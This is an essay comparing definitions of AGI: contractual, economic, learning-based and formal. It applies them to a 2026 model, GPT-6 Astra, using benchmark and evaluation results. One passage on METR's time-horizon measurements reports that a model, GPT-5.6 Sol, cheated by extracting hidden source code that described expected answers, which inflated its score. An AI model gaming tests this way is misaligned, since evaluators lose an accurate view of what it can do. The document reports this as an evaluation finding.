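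Another problem with counting by value is that automation changes prices. If the machine's owner sells the work of the two high earners for $10,000 each, the total value of all work in this economy falls to $260,000. The machine's share drops from 62.5% to under 8%, although it does the same work as before. An evaluator could avoid this by using the jobs and wages of a fixed year, such as 2018, but a fixed list goes out of date. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, so a fleet of self-driving farm machines might already do most economically valuable work if judged by the jobs of that year.

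The Charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, an AI that could do every office job might still not meet the definition because it couldn't do physical jobs such as repairing roofs.

OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". This is a weaker condition, since a dishwasher is automated but not highly autonomous. When it announced Microsoft's first investment that July, OpenAI (2019) described a system that could master more fields of study than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". These standards differ, since most paid work doesn't require world-class expertise, and a machine with a great deal of expertise might be unable to do the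 work of a hotel kitchen.

### The Microsoft contract

This vagueness mattered for seven years because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

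The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is the same as the Charter's except that it replaces "systems" with "a highly autonomous system", so a single system had to do most of the work.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit requirement to the definition. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this requirement as an addition to the work criterion, and notes that OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

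A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it does not measure how many kinds of work a system can do. A narrow program that chose advertisements extremely well might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do any job would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so the two companies could still have disagreed about whether a system that had not yet earned the money qualified.

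OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

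Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members or criteria. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

The arrangement lasted six months. In a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with fixed dates. Microsoft's license, no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion.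 The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that the term "AGI" no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement.

The companies needed a definite cutoff, which scientists can usually do without. A psychologist who studies how teenagers mature can measure judgment, patience and independence separately, without deciding on which day someone becomes an adult. A colleague who prefers another definition can publish different results. But a bartender has to decide whether to serve a customer, so the law sets a minimum age, even though people mature gradually.

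AI researchers can report a system's scores and let readers apply whichever definition they like, but Microsoft needed to know at any given time whether it still had the right to sell a product. The two companies also had opposite interests, since an early declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations and ended Microsoft's rights. An expert panel reduces the danger that one side will decide in its own favor, but the experts still need a criterion. Using a fixed date instead removes the need to decide whether AGI exists, but the contract then no longer provides any evidence on that question.

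### Measuring paid work

Researchers have begun to test AI on samples of real work. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which include drafting a legal brief and preparing a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about 71% on the same measure.

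The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects had taken them about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's, and at launch the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026, but comparing it with GDPval's launch results shows that models released within months of each other could look close to replacing professionals or nowhere near it, depending on whether they were tested on well-specified tasks or complete projects.

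A job involves more than a series of separate assignments. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop is weak evidence, since plenty of human owners lose money too. But paying the rent on time is easy, and a benchmark of separate assignments would not show that a manager forgets to do it.

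Even a perfect test of whole jobs might not predict what happens to employment. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, argues that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did. E-mail, for example, replaced most letters without robots that deliver mail. Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, and a separate finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. Both could be true if growing companies adopt AI and hire experienced people to supervise it.

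### A banned system and a bundle of programs

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that could do nearly every office job well, but the government forbids anyone to use it, so it does no paid work and earns no money. If AGI means doing most of the work in the economy, this system isn't AGI, but it would become AGI soon after the government lifted the ban, without any change to the machine. A definition of competence shouldn't give this result, just as a surgeon doesn't lose her skill when her license expires. The Charter's definition avoids this problem if "outperform" means that a system *could* do the work better. But then evaluators can't use economic statistics to determine whether a system qualifies, and have to rely on incomplete tests such as GDPval.

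Suppose that a thousand narrow programs together do most paid work, but each can do only one occupation, such as keeping accounts or driving trucks. They seem to meet the Charter's definition, because it uses the plural "systems". The contract's definition uses the singular, so it would exclude them unless someone added a small program to pass each request to the right specialist and called the whole collection one system.

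The collection would score very well on the employment test. Nilsson saw this possibility, and in the same article he argued against building special-purpose systems to reach the goal. He wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. His test does not enforce that preference, because it measures the fraction of jobs done and not how the machines came to do them. If a new occupation arose, an educable system could learn it, while the collection could not do it until engineers built another program. An evaluator who used a fixed list of jobs from 2018 would miss this difference.

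Defenders of work-based definitions can reply that this difference matters little to policymakers. The Foresight Institute's essay *AI* calls the ability to do human jobs a reasonable test of intelligence, and adds that this test also shows when AI will have a major economic impact. A truck driver who loses his job needs the same help whether a general system or a narrow one replaced him, and the government loses the same income tax.

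This is a good reason to measure how much work AI does, but a weaker reason to call the result AGI. The thousand programs would transform the economy though none of them is general, and OpenAI's Charter expects AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI. Policy also covers more than employment. The banned system would put nobody out of work, but its government would still have to worry about someone stealing it. Sarma and colleagues recommend adjusting workforce policy in response to observed labor market effects, such as job losses, and basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do.

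## Definitions based on learning and adaptation

Some researchers would not consider the thousand narrow programs intelligent, because the programs could not take up a new occupation. These researchers judge a system more by how well it handles situations nobody prepared it for than by what it can already do.

Most intelligence tests do not directly measure the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call them "static" because they check what a person knows and can solve at the time of the test. A child who has had little schooling may do badly on such a test and still learn faster than her classmates. In a "dynamic" test, the examiner would also teach, setting a series of problems and giving feedback to see how quickly the child improves. Dynamic tests are not yet well established because they take a lot of the examiner's time and give her more chances to bias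 the result. When the test is for a machine, another program can act as the examiner.

### A score over all environments

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter compared ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice the bias and change its guess.

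$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. The formula multiplies *V* for each environment by a weight, 2 to the power of −*K*, and adds up the results.

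The weight halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents, on average, for making the simpler guess.

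*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Any weights with a finite total must become small for nearly all environments, but they need not halve with each additional bit of complexity. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, so it does not determine how much each environment should count in a measure of intelligence.

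The formula does give sensible results in some clear cases. Deep Blue played chess very well, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue would score poorly in other environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude program that only records which actions have brought rewards in the past would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment. Consciousness affects the score only if it changes how well the agent performs.

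### Why the programming language matters

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three. The shortest programs for A, B and C are 2, 3 and 5 bits long in one programming language, but all 3 bits long in another.

| Environment | *K* (weight), first language | *K* (weight), second language | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
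|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.125) | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 (0.125) | 3 (0.125) | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 (0.03125) | 3 (0.125) | 0 | 0.6 |

In the first language, the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.244. In the second, the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist 0.225, so the ranking reverses even though the agents are the same.

Program lengths differ because one language may have a single command for something that another has to spell out. But a program can always include a translator from the other language, so switching languages never increases *K* by more than the length of the translator. For many purposes this makes the choice of language unimportant, since a thousand extra bits hardly matter to a file of a billion bits. In the formula for universal intelligence, however, *K* is an exponent, so ten extra bits make a weight about a thousand times smaller.

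Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that it can be serious. Their example used AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score in a given language. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the language is changed to one that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI's score falls almost to 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

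The new language need not differ much from the old one. Adding about ten bits to every ordinary program cuts its weight to about a thousandth, which leaves 99.9% of the weight for the trap.

Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some language gives it almost the highest possible score. Such a language puts most of the weight on an environment where any departure from that agent's behavior leads to zero reward forever. They consider this language unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard language leaves open which standard to use.

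Researchers could agree on a language, as they agree on the length of a meter. Comparisons would then be consistent, but an agent's rank would depend partly on the language chosen. A ranking that stayed the same in many ordinary languages would be more convincing.

Even with an agreed language, no program can compute *K* in every case. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string of digits whose shortest program is over a million bits long. But this longer program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, a researcher can often find a short program for an environment but cannot be sure that there is no shorter one, because some shorter candidates may run forever without giving any sign of it.

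Legg and Hutter accept this, since they were offering a definition rather than a test. They suggest estimating the score by trying an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also accounts for running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on building such a test and acknowledged that it was not straightforward.

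### Chollet's learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, rather than skill itself. ARC Prize, the organization that runs his tests, explains that developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system itself can generalize. Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. The first has learned far more from each game, but it would deserve less credit if its programmer had written the winning strategy into it.

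Chollet's definition therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a range of tasks, given what it knows before it starts ("priors"), the practice or data it gets ("experience"), and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met ("generalization difficulty"). Roughly, a system is more intelligent the less familiar the tasks it masters are, and the less prior knowledge and practice it needs to master them. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

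Chollet's definition can give the opposite result from universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent only on its performance, whether it uses a clever method or an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. Chollet's definition would give the table almost no credit, because all of its answers are priors.

A system could also be an AGI in Chollet's sense but be unable to do any job on its first day. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently shows intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That doubt seems right. Most people would call an elderly judge intelligent if she reasoned brilliantly about a difficult case, even if she was slow to learn new software. Chollet's definition is better suited to predicting how a system will handle a job that doesn't exist yet.

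### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, with a "before" and an "after" grid in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that turns "before" into "after", which might be to fill in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. To control for priors, the puzzles use only basic ideas that people grasp in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. To control for experience, different puzzles use different rules, and the organizers keep some puzzles secret.

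ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but more of its puzzles combine several rules, and its designers tried to exclude puzzles that a program could solve by testing huge numbers of possible rules. People solve the puzzles easily, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the secret ones.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive environments, which makes it a dynamic test in Legg and Hutter's sense. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The organizers also compare how many actions a system takes with how many people take. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. But ARC Prize warns that even a perfect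 score would not prove AGI.

None of the three versions fully measures intelligence as Chollet defined it. The percentage of puzzles solved measures skill, and it reflects efficiency only if the puzzles are really new to the solver. A company could train a model on a million similar puzzles that it generated itself. The secret puzzles would still have new rules, but the model would have practiced that kind of puzzle far more than any person. Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3 is an improvement because it records how much experience the system needs during the test. But it leaves out experience from training, and there is no agreed way to calculate how much of that training helps with a particular puzzle.

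### Adapting with limited resources

Legg and Hutter quote Pei Wang's 1995 definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". An emergency room doctor needs this ability because she has to start treatment before the test results arrive and has no time to consider every disease that could cause the symptoms.

Legg and Hutter object that the condition about resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition does not need to mention them. If someone discovered a much more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they had plenty of resources. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not seem more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

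Wang's definition specifies the conditions under which a system must adapt. It doesn't divide intelligence by brain size, so it avoids the rat objection, which is a good argument against definitions that do. AIXI is a clearer example of the disagreement between Wang's definition and Legg and Hutter's. Before each action, AIXI considers every possible environment and future, which no physical machine could do. It is the most intelligent agent possible according to Legg and Hutter's formula, but it doesn't meet Wang's definition because it never runs short of computing power.

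Wang's condition is useful to engineers because a method that works with unlimited computation may be useless when computation is limited. However, the definition provides no scale for measuring how much more intelligent the doctor is than a mouse, since both adapt under pressure.

Michael Timothy Bennett also defined intelligence in terms of adaptation in 2025, and described AGI as an "artificial scientist". Research is a demanding test of adaptation because a scientist has to choose a question, design an experiment and change her mind when the result is unexpected, and she cannot look up the answer. But most adults could not do original research, so this standard is well above ordinary human ability. The definition also needs a separate requirement of breadth, since a program might make discoveries in one branch of chemistry and be incompetent at everything else.

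### Whether anything can be fully general

Some critics argue that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method of learning or searching is better than any other on average across all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known of these theorems in 1997.

For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits in a row of three zeros and ones and has to guess the third. There are eight possible rows. For each pair of opening digits, one row ends in 0 and another ends in 1, so any guess is right for one row and wrong for the other. Every program that follows a fixed rule therefore gets exactly four of the eight rows right, whether it repeats the last digit, switches it or ignores what it has seen.

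The argument holds only if all eight rows count equally. If rows such as 000 and 111 are more common than the rest, a program that repeats the last digit does better than one that switches. Legg and Hutter's formula gives environments unequal weights, so they are right that the standard theorems do not apply to it.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use a no-free-lunch argument to reject universal intelligence as infeasible. They add that a system with finite energy will have almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. But this assumes that learning one task never helps with another, whereas a child who learns to add does not have to learn every sum separately.

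Leike and Hutter also proved that an ordinary computer could run agents that score as close to AIXI as we like. Their proof uses a table of AIXI's first moves, which would be extremely large and which nobody knows how to fill in. These large practical obstacles do not come from the no-free-lunch theorems.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of encountering each one, a method of scoring, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A system must also meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning new tasks quickly and judging its own chances of success accurately. Majumdar offers several proofs that AGI is relative, fragile and impossible to certify, but they need stronger assumptions than the paper's summary suggests.

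To prove that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the mix of tasks, Majumdar takes one task that a system does well and another that it does badly. The system passes if the first is the only task and fails if the second is. This result holds for the pass marks Majumdar chooses, but nobody would use a single task to test generality. The proof leaves open whether some system could pass on every reasonable mix of tasks.

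Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, but the theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks and a system succeeds at 98%. If evaluators replace 1% of the tasks, chosen at random, with tasks the system always fails, it will still succeed at about 97%. They would have to replace just over 3% to bring it below 95%. Only a system exactly at the pass mark could lose its AGI status through an arbitrarily small change.

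The proof that no system can be robust to every kind of disturbance, such as rewording the tasks, has a similar gap. Majumdar's condition allows performance to drop on a certain share of tasks, but the proof treats a drop on any share as a violation. The proof works only if the allowed share is zero or the disturbance affects a larger share than allowed.

The last main result is that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding from a program's code whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But Rice's theorem is about programs with no limits on time or memory, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If there is a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, an examiner can run all the tests. Even where no method is infallible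 for all agents, an examiner can still collect good evidence about a particular agent. Majumdar concludes that an AI cannot improve itself by a process that depends on certifying its own generality, but this is a problem only for a process that demands certainty.

A more modest version of Majumdar's view is compatible with these objections. "This system is an AGI" is incomplete without specified tasks and resources, just as the ranking in the toy case was incomplete without a chosen language.

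### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather give up the term "AGI". They argue that humans seem general only because we cannot see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that plays much better is not especially hard to write. Many animals also do things that people do poorly, such as navigating by echoes.

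As a replacement, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to do best, and see no reason for an AI that predicts protein shapes to fold laundry as well.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These claims are compatible, because what a brain could compute with unlimited resources tells us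 little about how competent anyone can become in a lifetime.

SAI has some of the same problems as the definitions it is meant to replace. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to fast learners if we average over all possible tasks. SAI avoids this problem only by restricting the tasks to those that people can do or that have "utility", a term that Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. A supporter of AGI could restrict the tasks in the same way.

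Learning speed is also harder to measure than they suggest, because an evaluator still has to decide which tasks to time. Unlike Chollet, they do not correct for prior knowledge, so a system that already had a skill would appear to learn it instantly. Their case for specialization is stronger as engineering advice. A company that wants the best possible protein model probably shouldn't spend part of its budget training the model to do laundry. But that does not show that one system cannot be good at both.

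AGI does not require full generality, and this is the best reply to the claim that nothing is fully general. A general hospital can treat most of the diseases its patients have, though not every disease that is biologically possible. The real world also has regularities that most mathematically possible worlds lack. Objects usually stay where we leave them, and similar causes usually have similar effects. A system that relies on these regularities would do badly in a world without them, but it doesn't need to work in such a world to count as AGI.

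This is enough to answer the no-free-lunch argument. Evaluators still have to choose tasks, but definitions based on learning have an advantage because they don't require a complete list in advance. Evaluators can write new tasks after the developers finish the system, though they can only test for the kinds of novelty they think of.

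## Whether AGI had arrived by late 2026, judged by each definition

Greg Brockman's and Jensen Huang's declarations of September 2026 were both about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither man defined AGI, so the best way to evaluate their claims is to apply other people's definitions to Astra, one at a time.

### What people said about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed which model people might one day regard as the first AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the release. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the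 next one would cross most people's threshold.

That claim is about a period and other people's thresholds, so it could be true even if Astra is not AGI. Axios also reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." It was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026), and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. He had offered a definition in 2024, when he said that AI might reach AGI within five years if the term meant passing nearly every exam designed for humans, according to a Chinese commentary (吴, 2026).

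Nvidia profits when people believe that more chips produce more intelligence. According to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. It also promised 400,000 more. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). A commercial motive does not make Huang's statement false, but the statement cannot be checked without a definition of AGI.

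OpenAI's own leaders did not agree either. About a week before the release, Sam Altman told TIME that the company was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI. Huxiu adds that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put OpenAI 80% of the way there, a figure that means little unless the endpoint is defined. Altman had also recently called AGI "very poorly defined" on a podcast. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", though 吴 writes that he only came close to saying so.

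ARC Prize, whose test produced Astra's most famous score, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "We are not claiming that it is AGI." Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### Why Astra has two ARC scores

Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written. The other harness used features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history when it grew too long.

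Similarly, a detective who woke up every morning remembering only what was in her notebook might write excellent notes and still waste time rediscovering why she had ruled out a suspect. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort setting. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting and solved the games more than three times as fast. Most of its failures with the standard harness therefore seem to reflect lost reasoning, not an inability to understand the games.

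吴 treats 62.7% as roughly the model's ability and 99.9% as the ability of a whole optimized system. That is partly right, but the reasoning preserved in that system is the model's own. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it is the same for all of them. The other harness is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, since the human players also remembered what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize reports both scores, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

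With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who finished it. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even after learning to win.

Neither score is a percentage of AGI. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but less than 8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Anyone who had taken the first two scores as proof of a general ability to handle new problems would have been badly wrong about the third. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 could mislead in the same way, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

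### Mathematics, office work and another model's proof

Astra's other scores vary widely. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (extremely hard mathematics problems), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks), and 41.4% on AutomationBench (tasks resembling ordinary office procedures). The AutomationBench score was still the best in the comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 31.4%.

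These figures include no human score, so they don't show how Astra compares with an office worker. Astra was also not ahead of its rivals on every test. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, while Fable 5.1 scored 65%. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it also trailed Fable 5.1 on programming tests. If Astra's scores make it AGI, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1, which came out two days earlier, would not qualify too.

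Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then turned it into a form that a computer could check. This work doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof itself. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, and it may help explain why Altman was expecting an internal AGI by the end of the year, but it is not evidence that Astra, the model OpenAI was selling in September, was AGI.

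Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped to reduce that number to 186.

### How long a task Astra can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a "50% time horizon" of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself usually finishes much sooner. The tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

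The horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

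A horizon of a week does not mean that Astra can do a week of anyone's job. METR compares models with skilled people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would be faster. Its original tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score.

Scoring can be difficult even when a computer checks the answers. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

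The models did poorly on the tasks in the November update that require judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own figures with METR-style horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

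Newer models have not closed this gap. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, probably achieved with the companies' own software. That month, the research organization Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Epoch is a single, demanding employer, but its test is closer than any puzzle to what work-based definitions describe.

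### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6 Astra. "Not measured" means that the evidence described here is not enough for a verdict.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability, even if uneven (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Astra can attempt almost anything a user can put into words |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Met | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
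| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Not measured | Requires comparison with skilled adults on most tasks, and there is no agreed list |
| A well-educated adult's abilities in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not measured | Their paper scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Above the adult median on ten faculties (a profile from Burnell and colleagues, who don't call it AGI) | Not measured | Requires giving the same tests to a large sample of people |
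| Self-understanding, self-control and learning to solve new problems (Goertzel and Pennachin) | Not measured | Astra learns new games, but there is no agreed test of self-understanding |
| The employment test (Nilsson) | Not met | The jobs include cleaning houses |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not measured | No test covers most paid work, though the office results are discouraging |
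| Every task done better and more cheaply than by people (surveys of AI researchers) | Not met | Astra cannot repair a roof, for example |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not measured | Astra has shown this only in small games |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not measured | Nobody can calculate the exact score, and there is no pass mark |
| Quickly learning to outperform humans at any human task (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Not measured | Nobody has timed Astra's learning across such tasks |

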